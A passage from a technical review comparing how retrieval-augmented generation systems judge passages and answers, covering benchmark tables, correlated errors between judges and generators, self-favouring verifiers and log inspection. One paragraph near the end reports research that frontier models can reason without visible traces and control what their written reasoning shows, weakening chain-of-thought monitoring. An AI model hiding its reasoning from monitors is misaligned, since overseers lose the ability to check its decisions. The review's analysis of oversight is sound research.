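| Ordinary RAG | 52.8 | 59.2 | 39.0 | 53.2 |
| Self-RAG | 54.9 | 81.2 | 72.4 | 67.3 |
| Corrective RAG | 59.8 | 74.1 | 75.6 | 68.6 |
| Both combined | 61.8 | 86.2 | 74.8 | 67.2 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for biographies, which are scored with FActScore. This metric splits a text into small factual claims and measures how many of them a reference source supports.

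Corrective RAG leads on the three tasks with short answers, and Self-RAG leads on biographies by 7.1 points. This fits their designs, since only Self-RAG checks each sentence for support. Any of a biography's many sentences can add a detail that the passages lack. When the answer is just "politician", there is little to check, and the quality of the passages matters more. Combining the two systems gives the best results on biographies and PopQA, so cleaner passages and sentence-by-sentence checks seem to help in different ways. On the other two tasks, the combination does slightly worse than corrective RAG alone.

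Some of these gaps mean less than they seem to. The 1.3-point gap on ARC-Challenge could easily be chance. On PubHealth, ordinary RAG gets 39.0% of true-or-false questions right, which is worse than random guessing. The generator was probably failing to reply in the right form, so better judging may not explain all of corrective RAG's 36.6-point gain. On PopQA, the revised paper reports 52.8% for ordinary RAG, up from 40.3% in the first version. This cuts corrective RAG's lead from 19.0 points to 7.0.

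Corrective RAG also benefits from Self-RAG's training in this test. Its biography score falls from 74.1 to 47.7 when plain Llama 2 replaces the Self-RAG-trained generator.

### The web search and the evaluator's training

Corrective RAG adds text from a web search, which could raise scores regardless of where the judge is placed. Yan and colleagues therefore also gave web results to ordinary RAG and Self-RAG, but only on PopQA. The table shows both systems' scores with and without web text.

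| PopQA accuracy, same generator | Without web text | With web text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 52.8% | 53.8% |
| Self-RAG | 54.9% | 57.9% |
| Corrective RAG | 56.7% | 59.8% |

The 56.7% comes from the test that forced the Correct action on every question, so the system filtered the retrieved passages and never searched the web. Corrective RAG leads Self-RAG by 4.9 points in the main results, but by only 1.8 when neither has web text and 1.9 when both do. With 1,399 questions, a lead of less than 2 points is roughly as large as its sampling error.

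Yan and colleagues conclude from the control that their gains come mainly from correction rather than the extra text. They point out that corrective RAG beats ordinary RAG with web text by 6.0 points, and that the combination beats Self-RAG with web text by 3.9. Both results are reasonable evidence for adding correction to an existing system, but much weaker evidence for choosing an evaluator over reflection tokens, because the gap in that comparison is only about two points.

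The evaluator's training on PopQA questions could account for those two points, and Yan and colleagues report no results for an evaluator trained on a different dataset. Corrective RAG also led by 3.2 points on PubHealth, where the evaluator had no such training, but that comparison did not control for web search.

Most of the lead also depends on how the system uses the scores. In the revised ablation, corrective RAG without the step that splits passages into strips and filters them gets 54.2% on PopQA, about the same as Self-RAG. A developer could filter the same way with an internal judge, by having the generator mark each strip as relevant or irrelevant before it writes.

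### Deliberately worse retrieval

Corrective RAG is meant for cases where retrieval fails, so a good retriever may hide its benefits. That is a reason to give some weight to the test in which Yan and colleagues deleted good PopQA passages and found that Self-RAG's accuracy fell more slowly with correction than without it.

The deletions affected only the local passages. When the evaluator rejected what was left, the system could still find the missing page on the web, while Self-RAG had only the remaining passages and its own memory. For example, if the retriever loses every passage about Henry Feilden the politician, an internal judge may correctly mark the rest as irrelevant but cannot retrieve the missing information about him.

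A reflection token could trigger the same web search if an operator programmed the system to search whenever the generator marks every passage irrelevant. The experiment does not test that version, or Self-RAG with web text under the same deletions. Both versions tested use reflection tokens, so the experiment does not test corrective RAG on its own either. The result supports having a second source and a judge that decides when to use it, but it does not show that the judge should be a separate model.

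### Multi-hop questions and a copied baseline

Yang and colleagues compared SIM-RAG, which uses a separate critic to accept or reject draft answers, with Self-RAG and Auto-RAG, which judge internally, on questions that need several facts. Auto-RAG fine-tunes Llama 3 to make its own retrieval decisions. The table gives exact-match scores, which Yang and colleagues say all come from Llama 3 generators.

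| System | Judge | Retriever | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | None | None | 55.7 | 20.0 | 26.4 |
| Ordinary RAG | None | E5 | 58.9 | 25.1 | 8.6 |
| Self-RAG | Internal | E5 | 38.2 | 17.1 | 12.1 |
| Auto-RAG | Internal | E5 | 56.7 | 31.9 | 38.8 |
| SIM-RAG, larger critic | Separate | BM25 | 70.7 | 32.7 | 34.1 |

SIM-RAG beats Self-RAG by more than 15 points on every dataset. It is 14 points ahead of Auto-RAG on TriviaQA, almost level with it on HotpotQA and 4.7 points behind it on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Auto-RAG is slightly ahead on HotpotQA by F1, at 44.3 to 43.3.

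The retrievers differ too. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the query, while E5 compares learned representations of their meaning. Yang and colleagues suggest that E5 may have given the other systems an advantage. That isn't certain, because when Li and colleagues ran S2G-RAG with both retrievers, its exact-match scores were 0.9 to 2.7 points lower with E5.

Self-RAG's scores in this table are strangely low. It does worse than Llama 3 without retrieval on all three datasets, including by 17.5 points on TriviaQA. The scoring rule may explain part of this. Self-RAG's F1 on TriviaQA is 15 points above its exact match, while the gap for SIM-RAG is 5. Many of Self-RAG's answers probably contain the right words along with others. Its original tests counted such answers as correct.

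Yang and colleagues also took the figures from someone else's run, in *FlashRAG* (2024), a toolkit that reimplements 16 RAG methods in a common framework. They describe the run as a Llama 3 replication, but Asai and colleagues trained Llama 2. *RAGLAB* (2024), a competing toolkit, notes that *FlashRAG* has no training functions, so a Llama 3 version would have needed training elsewhere. *RAGLAB* also criticises the way *FlashRAG* aligns the generators. If two methods run on different underlying models, a difference in their results may come from the models rather than the methods.

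Li and colleagues report the same three scores for Self-RAG, 38.2, 17.1 and 12.1, in their S2G-RAG results, so Self-RAG's low scores in the two papers come from one measurement. S2G-RAG, which uses a separate judge, scores 71.1, 42.0 and 39.0 with the same retriever. Copying results can also introduce errors. Ordinary RAG's exact match on 2WikiMultiHopQA is 8.6 in one paper and 10.6 in the other, although the F1 is identical.

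### Both designs in one test system

Running every method with the same generator, passages and length limits avoids some of these problems. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) did this with Llama 3 70B as the generator. The paper focuses on a third system, also with a separate judge, that estimates how much the retrieved sources disagree and then answers, explains the disagreement or declines to answer. Self-RAG and corrective RAG were baselines. The first three rows of the table report exact match, and the last two cover the part of the Comprehensive RAG Benchmark with unreliable or contradictory passages.

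| Measure | Ordinary RAG | Self-RAG | Corrective RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive RAG Benchmark | 45.2% | 51.4% | 54.1% |
| ConflictQA | 38.4% | 45.1% | 48.6% |
| MuSiQue | 48.2% | 52.1% | 54.5% |
| Responses with an unsupported or contradicted claim | 68.4% | 52.1% | 45.3% |
| Questions declined | 5.2% | 18.4% | 25.1% |

In Hossain and colleagues' comparison, Corrective RAG beats Self-RAG by 2.4 to 3.5 points on exact match. However, their version of Self-RAG appears to imitate the reflection tokens through prompts. The original method fine-tunes the generator, but they describe no fine-tuning, only the standard instruction-tuned Llama. They also count three separate model calls per question for Self-RAG, which suggests separate prompts for judging and writing, because a trained generator writes its judgments as part of the answer.

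Hossain and colleagues' version of corrective RAG probably differs from the original too. They count four language-model calls for it, which suggests that a language model replaces the small T5 evaluator as the judge. They warn that their results compare matched systems and do not reproduce the original papers. So the exact-match scores compare two prompted workflows, and a trained internal judge might have done better.

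Corrective RAG made unsupported claims in 6.8 percentage points fewer responses than Self-RAG, but it also declined to answer 6.7 points more of the questions. If refusals contain no unsupported claims, about 64% of the answers that Self-RAG attempted contained at least one, compared with 60% for corrective RAG. Most of the improvement therefore comes from answering less often. Declining may be right when the sources conflict, but the gain in judgement is smaller than the raw difference.

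Hossain and colleagues also list 12 to 19 gigabytes of graphics memory for these systems, but a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 35 gigabytes for its weights alone, even at four bits per weight. Either the figures leave out the generator or the description of the set-up contains an error.

*Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff, 2026) does use a Self-RAG model with trained tokens. It compared Self-RAG with RECOMP, which uses a separate model to compress the passages before the generator reads them. The task was relation completion, where a system has to fill in a missing fact such as where a person studied. Both systems used ten passages per question from the same Wikipedia collection. Self-RAG had the higher exact match on both datasets, 54.2% to 37.1% on MALT and 52.1% to 47.5% on WikiData5M.

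This is the clearest result in favour of the trained tokens, but RECOMP's separate model is a compressor and outputs no verdicts. RECOMP's generator was also a general-purpose Llama 2 chat model, while Self-RAG's was specially trained. Self-RAG's lead on WikiData5M shrank from 8.6 points for pairs of names that often appear together in the collection to 2.2 points for the rarest pairs.

Alam and colleagues then beat both systems without fine-tuning. They added alternative phrasings of the relation to the search, so that a search for "educated at" also finds "alma mater", and had GPT-4o-mini summarise the passages. With the same Llama 2 chat model that RECOMP used, their system scored 58.6% and 59.1%. The system that lost to Self-RAG and the one that beat it both pass the text through a separate model first, so using a separate model does not predict the result.

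### The trained component tends to win

An experiment from October 2023, the same month as Self-RAG, helps explain the pattern. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) compared an external filter with training the generator to cope with bad passages.

Their filter was a model with 407 million parameters that predicts whether one text follows from another. Llama 2 13B answered each question twice, with and without retrieved text. The system used the answer based on retrieval if the filter gave at least a 50% probability that the text supported it, and the answer from memory otherwise. In one of their examples, the question is who plays Jason in the television series *General Hospital*. The model answers correctly from memory, but incorrectly after reading about an actor named Jason who played a character called Cooper.

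The top Google result improved answers on three of the five datasets and made them worse on the other two. Adding the filter stopped retrieval from making answers worse on any dataset, but the gains shrank because the filter also rejected useful passages. On multi-hop questions, every intermediate answer had to pass the filter, so a single rejection discarded the retrieved text for the whole question.

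As an alternative to the filter, Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on questions paired with the top-ranked passage, a low-ranked one or a random one, in equal proportions. They trained on 1,000 questions from one dataset and about 400 to 500 from each of two others. The fine-tuned generator beat both the filter and ordinary retrieval on all three datasets. When given random passages, it did about as well as a model fine-tuned without retrieval, so it had largely learned to ignore useless text. Unlike Self-RAG, it does not output a judgment of the passages.

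These results favour the generator, while SIM-RAG's favour a separate critic, but in both cases the component trained for the task did better. Yoran and colleagues' filter was trained on general-purpose sentence pairs, while their generator was trained on questions from the benchmarks. When Yang and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to judge its own drafts, it nearly matched SIM-RAG's trained critic on TriviaQA but not on the multi-hop datasets. Corrective RAG's lead over Self-RAG on short answers is likewise largest on PopQA, the dataset its evaluator was trained on.

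The choice of generator can matter more than training the judge. When Li and colleagues replaced Llama 3 with GPT-4o-mini for answering and selecting sentences, but kept the trained judge and the BM25 retriever, exact match rose from 43.3% to 51.0% on HotpotQA and from 41.7% to 53.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Training the judge had added 4.1 points on HotpotQA. Comparing systems with different generators can therefore hide the judge's effect or make it appear to have one when it doesn't.

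A separate judge may also have less to add when the generator has learned to search well. Luo's better judge did not raise Search-R1's accuracy, but Luo's aim was to stop unnecessary searches, so this is not a full test of what a judge could contribute.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of placement. That would require training an internal judge, a separate judge and an adapter on the same labels, then testing all three with the same generator, passages and options after a bad verdict. The closest is the PopQA test with web text on both sides, where the separate judge leads by 1.9 points but has an advantage in training. The evidence about when to judge is better. Checking sentences during writing gave Self-RAG its lead on biographies, and correcting the passages first added another five points, so a developer with the resources for both has good reason to use both for long answers.

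## Whether a separate judge makes different mistakes from the generator

A judge is most valuable on the questions that the generator gets wrong, because on the others it can at best leave a good answer alone. Two equally accurate judges can therefore differ greatly in value, depending on whether they fail on the same questions as the generator. The usual argument for a separate judge is that different weights and training should lead it to make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues keep SIM-RAG's critic separate from the generator for a related reason. They want to avoid the bias of self-critique, and they cite doubts that language models are self-aware enough to criticise their own work.

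### How often both fail

Suppose the generator is wrong on a share p of questions and the judge gives the wrong verdict on a share q. If r is the correlation between the two kinds of failure, both fail on this share of questions:

P(both fail) = pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

A wrong answer passes the check when the generator and the judge both fail. The share of cases in which this happens is the sum of two terms. The first is the share expected if the two failed independently. The second is the covariance of their failures, which is the correlation between the failures multiplied by their standard deviations.

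If p and q are both 0.2, then pq is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16, which gives these results:

| Correlation r | Both fail | Wrong answers approved | Right answers rejected | Approved answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% | 20% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The judge is 80% accurate in every row, but in the last one it approves everything and is useless.

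The correlation between the judge's errors and the generator's does not show why they coincide. A judge that approves every answer has a correlation of 1 even if it has no particular blind spot, and one that rejects every answer has a correlation of −1. The verdicts that Yang and colleagues report for SIM-RAG's critic imply correlations between its errors and GPT-4's of about −0.05 on TriviaQA, −0.51 on HotpotQA and −0.36 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. These values are negative mostly because the critic is strict, so its mistakes are usually rejections of correct drafts. To find shared blind spots, researchers have to compare several judges on the same wrong answers.

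### Four routes to a shared error

If a judge and a generator share weights, neither can draw a distinction that the network fails to represent. Even with different weights, they can start from the same base model or learn from labels from the same source. They can also be given the same misleading passage.

| Design | Weights | Base model | Source of the judge's labels | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
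| Self-RAG | Shared | Shared | A critic that imitates GPT-4 | Shared |
| Adapter judge | Mostly shared | Shared | Varies by adapter | Shared |
| Corrective RAG | Separate | Separate (T5 and Llama 2) | Wikipedia page titles | Shared |
| SIM-RAG | Separate | Separate (Flan-T5 and Llama 3 or GPT-4) | Whether the generator's drafts were right | Shared, plus the generator's rationale |
| S2G-RAG | Separate | Same family (Llama 3.2 and Llama 3) | GPT-4o-mini | Shared |

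The critic that labelled Self-RAG's training text and the smaller of Self-RAG's two generators both start from Llama 2 7B. A confusion in that base model can therefore affect both the labels and the generator that learns from them. Corrective RAG's evaluator learned from Wikipedia titles, which are a crude guide to relevance, but there is no obvious reason for the errors they cause to match Llama 2's.

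S2G-RAG's judge is only partly separate from its generator. The judge belongs to the same model family as the usual generator, and GPT-4o-mini, which Li and colleagues also used as a generator, had labelled the judge's training data.

A misleading passage can affect every design. If the generator repeats a false claim from a passage, a support judge will correctly find that the passage supports the claim, whether or not the judge shares the generator's weights. Corrective RAG's web search might find a better source, but the false passage would probably score high enough to prevent the search.

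A judge that reads the generator's reasoning can also be misled by it, according to *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026). The paper compared judges that could see the reasoning behind an answer with judges that could not. When the reasoning was visible, a model approved answers at similar rates whether it was judging its own answer or acting as an external judge. SIM-RAG's critic could have this problem, although a rationale can also help it by exposing a claim that the documents do not contain.

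### Models that check their own answers

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour their own errors, using six open-weight models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, with the source of each answer hidden. The analysis adjusted for differences in how readily each judge approves answers and how hard each model's errors are to detect. For all six models, the odds of approving a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was the model's own. A model that approved half of the other models' wrong answers would thus approve about 70% to 90% of its own comparable ones.

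Having the models solve the question again with the proposed answer hidden helped little, since they repeated the original error or gave a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. A narrower check worked better, so the same weights can evidently produce a more useful verdict when the question is more specific. In this check, the model identified one visible difference between the proposed answer and a rival, then examined the image for that difference with both answers hidden. It then withdrew approval from 23.9% of the wrong answers it had approved and 12.1% of the right ones. For the Feilden question, a similar check might test only whether a passage describes a member of Parliament.

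The effect may not be the same size for text. In the same paper, five models wrongly approved answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical image questions than on general ones.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models on nine sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. They measured a judge's value as

verifier gain = accuracy of approved answers − accuracy of all answers

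In the worked example above, the gain is 14 points with no correlation, 6 points at r = 0.5 and zero at r = 1. Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when a model judged its own answers and the largest when the judge came from a different model family. Even across families, the gain shrank as the two models' solutions became more similar.

Reasoning training made models less useful for judging their own answers and more useful for judging those of other model families. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check themselves while answering, so another check by the same model adds little. They found signs of self-checking in 96% of Qwen3's answers but only 1–2% of Llama 3's. Self-checks by search agents, which work similarly to reasoning models, could also have limited value for this reason.

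Lu and colleagues prompted general-purpose models to act as judges and gave them no passages. These judges helped less with factual questions than with mathematics and logic, because checking a fact from memory takes much the same knowledge as answering the question. A RAG judge can read the passage instead, so it may do better on facts than these results suggest.

Judges also find it harder to catch a stronger generator's errors. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check steps in difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught errors least often in its own responses. But GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily in the responses of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports the same pattern across 15 judges and 15 generators. Weak generators make more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, and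 these are easier to catch. Replacing the generator with a stronger one can therefore reduce the number of errors but make an existing judge more likely to miss those that remain.

### When GPT-4 judged its own drafts

In the most direct comparison for retrieval, Yang and colleagues replaced SIM-RAG's 783-million-parameter critic with GPT-4, which was also writing the drafts. GPT-4 nearly matched the critic on TriviaQA but did substantially worse on the two multi-hop datasets. Yang and colleagues suspect that it approved too many wrong drafts.

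Approving wrong drafts would do more harm on the multi-hop sets, where most drafts are wrong. If a judge approved as many right drafts as SIM-RAG's critic but also 20% of the wrong ones, about 92% of the drafts it approved on TriviaQA would be right, compared with 49% on HotpotQA.

The result fits the argument for separation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of separation, because the small critic had trained on labelled drafts while GPT-4 had only a prompt. To isolate it, Yang and colleagues would have needed to train both judges on the same labels, or to prompt a different large model to judge GPT-4's drafts. If that model had judged them as badly as GPT-4 did, training would be the likelier explanation for the difference.

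Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, found that a judge favoured its own system's output in a related task, filling gaps in a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, such as "Henry Master Feilden, occupation, politician". Their system uses Qwen2.5-7B to extract a missing fact from retrieved text and to check that the text supports it. When Qwen2.5-7B later graded these facts, it was more lenient than DeepSeek-V3. Kang and colleagues concluded that a system's own model overrates its output, and they relied on a different model's grades.

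However, a rival system also used Qwen2.5-7B to generate facts, and Qwen2.5-7B was not unusually lenient when grading them. Favouring its own output therefore can't be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5-7B had already checked and passed the facts from Kang and colleagues' system, so it may have repeated its mistakes when it graded them later. An operator could create the same problem by using one model both to filter passages and to grade the finished answers.

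### Different models with the same errors

Using a different model as the judge does not guarantee different errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. These random baselines are probably too low, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

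Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and models with the same architecture also did so on the larger leaderboard. More accurate models shared more errors even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these factors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

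Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what this does to judging. They started from a standard measure of shared errors that corrects for chance:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each 80% accurate would agree on 68% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, k is 0.5, the same as r in the middle row of the first table. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for the probabilities that models assign to each option.

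They then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge tended to score models more similar to itself higher, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar errors, including when they came from different developers.

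These results concern general-purpose language models. A retrieval evaluator outputs only a score, so its errors might differ more from the generator's. Decision models have a similar form of output: they return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and write no text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two of them with three general-purpose judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already graded. On seven of the nine sets of texts, the models used the paper's own versions of the criteria, while the human raters had followed each benchmark's original instructions.

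The three general-purpose judges each graded 84 cases chosen from the most confident errors by Jev, one of the decision models. Of their 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, the expected rate would have been 50.3%, a baseline that already allows for each judge's tendency to give the same wrong grade to comparable texts. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the observed rate was 86.5% and the expected rate was 47.9%.

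The 96.0% figure overstates how often judges share errors in general, because it covers only the most confident errors. Over all of Jev's errors on the seven sets that supplied these cases, the share of repeated answers was about 9 to 34 points above the independent rate. Some of the errors are also debatable. Of the 72 confident errors with several human raters, 62 were on texts where the raters disagreed. The task was rubric grading, not retrieval, so the rates may not apply to judgements of relevance or support.

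Shared labels are one possible cause. An OpenAI model closely related to one of the three judges labelled some of the Decider's training examples. Jev's training data is not public, and Rao and Callison-Burch could not separate this explanation from others, such as unstated conventions that guided the human raters.

Shared errors limit what a second judge can add. An operator might let a decision model settle the cases where it is confident and send the rest to a larger model, but then the confident errors never reach the larger model, which would repeat most of them anyway. Even with thresholds chosen on the test data, combinations that started with Jev beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points when one of these three judges handled the uncertain cases. Corrective RAG also acts on confident scores without checking them again, since one high score is enough to skip the web search.

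### The same answers, judged with better evidence

A judge that gives its own model higher raw scores can appear biased when that model's answers are actually better. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem* (2026) reports that a Llama judge gave a Llama-based RAG system higher scores than three other judges did. The paper attributes this to the shared base model, but the Llama judge may also grade differently for other reasons.

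Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, avoided part of this problem by comparing judges on the same answers. They changed one fact in the passages for each of 300 questions. In one case, a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games became 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages, and then all three judged every answer against the original passages. For each answer, Selvam and Ghosh compared the verdict of the model that wrote it with the average verdict of the other two.

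On the 275 questions that passed the checks, models caught the planted errors in their own answers almost as often as the other judges did, with a difference of −0.5 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to 1.7). But Gemini caught 6.0 points more of its own errors than the other judges did, while GPT and Grok each caught nearly 4 points fewer, which could be chance.

A clearer gap appeared on answers that had avoided the planted error, where models flagged their own answers 4.3 points less often than the other judges did. Selvam and Ghosh do not read this as leniency, because their labels recorded only the planted error and an answer could contain others. A human reviewer examined 25 flags that looked like false alarms and found that none were, and that 22 identified real errors of another kind. The review shows that the labels were too narrow, but it does not rule out leniency, because if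 most flags are correct, a model that raises fewer on its own answers may be missing real errors.

The judges in this test also had better evidence than the generators. In a live system, both would normally read the altered passage, and a good support judge would approve "35%" whether or not it shared the generator's weights. The near-zero difference therefore suggests that sharing weights matters little when the error came from a bad passage and the judge has a good one. The test does not cover errors that come from the weights themselves.

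### Whether the judge is more capable

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared outside judges with self-judging on programming, mathematics and logic problems. They planted an error in an answer and had a model revise it twice, once with simulated user feedback and once without. They selected the cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error. A judge had to pick the better revision or declare a tie.

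| Model that wrote the revisions | Correct choices by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct choices by the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.8% | 67.6% |

The outside judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, helped only with Qwen3-8B, the much weaker model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this to the difference in capability, but the judge is also related to Gemini 3 Flash and unrelated to Qwen3-8B. Some of the benefit could therefore come from the judge and Qwen3-8B making different mistakes.

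Another of their tests supports the capability explanation. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B. It chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the planted error without help, but in only 72.2% of those where it needed feedback. It had written none of the revisions, so favouritism towards its own work cannot explain the gap. A judge may miss an error because the problem is too hard for it, even if it shares nothing with the generator.

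This is a particular concern when a small judge is paired with a strong generator. The judge needs a task easier than answering the question, such as checking whether a passage supports one sentence. SIM-RAG suggests that this can work, since its critic improved GPT-4's results despite being poor at answering multi-hop questions itself.

### Separate judges and independent judges

A separate judge has its own weights, but it is independent only if its errors are unrelated to the generator's, which the operator can establish only by testing the two together. Using a different model family makes independence more likely but does not guarantee it. A judge that shares the generator's weights can still reach a different decision. With IBM's answerability adapter, for example, the system declined many unanswerable questions that Granite alone would have answered.

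An operator can test whether a judge's mistakes are independent of the generator's by collecting the generator's wrong answers and measuring how many each candidate judge approves. The operator also needs to run the judges on right answers, because a judge that rejects nearly everything would do well on the wrong answers alone. In the worked example, two judges are both 80% accurate, but the one whose errors have no correlation with the generator's approves 20% of the wrong answers, while the one with a correlation of 0.5 approves 60%.

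Adding judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 20% when they are always wrong on the same cases. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a panel of GPT, Claude and Gemini models to grade RAG systems, but describes the panel as "not a guarantee of independence". Two of the three judge models were also among the systems they graded.

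Operators can also give the judge different evidence from what the generator saw. A judge with the same weights as the generator could find the second Henry Feilden by running a new search, while a different model that reads only the passage about the explorer could not.

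## How far each judge can be inspected and checked

Suppose a user asks for Henry Feilden's occupation and gets an answer about the wrong man. An investigator needs to know whether the system recorded its judgement of the passages, whether that judgement affected the answer, and whether it was correct. A system can do well on one of these points and badly on another. In a biography printed in the Self-RAG paper, the system wrote that the businessman Rory Tapner had run the private bank Coutts since 2010, but according to the retrieved passage he stepped down in 2015. The generator correctly labelled its sentence as contradicting the source, yet the sentence stayed in the answer because by default the scores only rank candidates and do not block any.

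### The log for the Feilden question

An operator can save a detailed log from both Self-RAG and corrective RAG. The two logs below use passages A (the politician), B (the explorer) and C (sourdough bread). The scores are invented, but the weights and thresholds are as published.

Self-RAG first decides whether to retrieve. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.20, the share for "yes" is 0.75, well above the usual threshold of 0.2. It then writes and scores one sentence per passage:

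| | Passage A | Passage B | Passage C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Sentence | "He was a Conservative politician." | "He was an Arctic explorer." | "He was a baker." |
| Support | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Usefulness | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Total | 2.29 | 2.25 | 0.20 |

The totals leave out the likelihood of each sentence, on the assumption that all three are equally likely.

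Corrective RAG's log covers the passages and what the system did with them:

| Step | Record |
|---|---|
| Passage scores | A 0.92, B 0.35, C −0.998 |
| Thresholds | 0.59 and −0.99 |
| Action | Correct, because A is above 0.59 |
| Text kept | A and B, both above −0.5 |
| Text discarded | C |
| Web search | None |
| Answer | "He was a Conservative politician." |

The first log links each sentence to a passage and shows that the politician won by only 0.04. The second shows a much clearer preference for A, but not which passage the generator used. If the answer had been "Arctic explorer", the investigator could see that B had reached the generator with a score of 0.35, and could consider raising the cut-off of −0.5.

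Self-RAG normally returns only the selected text with its reflection tokens. An operator who wants the full record also has to save the token probabilities and the rejected sentences.

### Whether the judgement changed the answer

An investigator can use Self-RAG's log to test how a verdict affected the answer by recalculating the totals without it. The politician still wins without the support scores, by 1.35 to 1.30, but the explorer wins without the relevance scores, by 1.35 to 1.34, so the relevance judgement decided this answer. Recalculation is enough for a one-sentence answer. In a longer one, a different first sentence would change what the generator writes next, so the investigator would have to run the system again.

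Some recorded verdicts cannot have any effect, such as the verdict on retrieval when the operator has set its threshold to 0.

For corrective RAG, the investigator has to change the action or remove a passage, then run the generator again. Yan and colleagues did something similar across a whole dataset by removing one action at a time. Their revised paper reports net losses of 0.3 to 1.7 points, but a larger number of answers could have changed, with improvements offsetting some of the losses. An operator would learn more by comparing the answers question by question.

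The only record a search agent leaves of its judgment is its written reasoning, which may omit what decided the verdict. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models can solve harder problems than before without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning contains when told to. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect written reasoning to become a weaker basis for monitoring as models become more capable. Neither group tested judges of retrieved passages, but their findings are a reason to check an agent's stated verdict by removing the passage and running the agent again.

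### Running the judge without the writer

Corrective RAG's evaluator takes only a question and a passage, so an investigator can test it without running the generator. They can store thousands of these pairs and score them again months later, or edit one word in a passage to see how the score changes.

The investigator can also reproduce Self-RAG's verdicts, but only with the model that wrote the answer. This means giving it the stored question, passage and sentence, then reading the probabilities of the next token. If the operator has replaced the generator, the investigator needs a saved copy of the old one. An adapter judge also depends on its base model, although the investigator can run it without generating a new answer.

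A separate judge loses much of this advantage if it is a commercial model that the provider can change or withdraw. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ispas, Simon and colleagues, 2025) objects that such judges are expensive and not very transparent. It uses small open-weight models instead and divides the work so that each step leaves a record. One step splits an answer into simple statements, so "Albert Einstein was born in Barcelona Spain, 1879" becomes separate statements about the country, the city and the year. The model labels each statement, and ordinary code calculates the share that pass, as in Self-MedRAG. An investigator can then see from the log which statement failed, whereas Self-RAG gives one support verdict for a whole sentence. However, the judges sample each output at random, so a second run can produce different labels. An investigator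 who needs the same verdict twice should turn sampling off or store the random seed.

### How Asai and colleagues checked the tokens

Self-RAG's generator is trained on reflection tokens from a critic model, which is itself trained on labels from GPT-4. Asai and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels against their own on 20 random examples of each token type, and the critic's labels against GPT-4's on a larger held-out set.

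| Judgement | GPT-4 agrees with the researchers | 95% interval for that figure | Critic agrees with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to retrieve | 95% | 76–99% | 93.8% |
| Relevance | 95% | 76–99% | 80.2% |
| Support | 90% | 70–97% | 93.5% |
| Usefulness | 80% | 58–92% | 73.5% |

The intervals are not in the paper. They come from a standard formula, the Wilson interval, for a proportion p observed in n examples, with z = 1.96:

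[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

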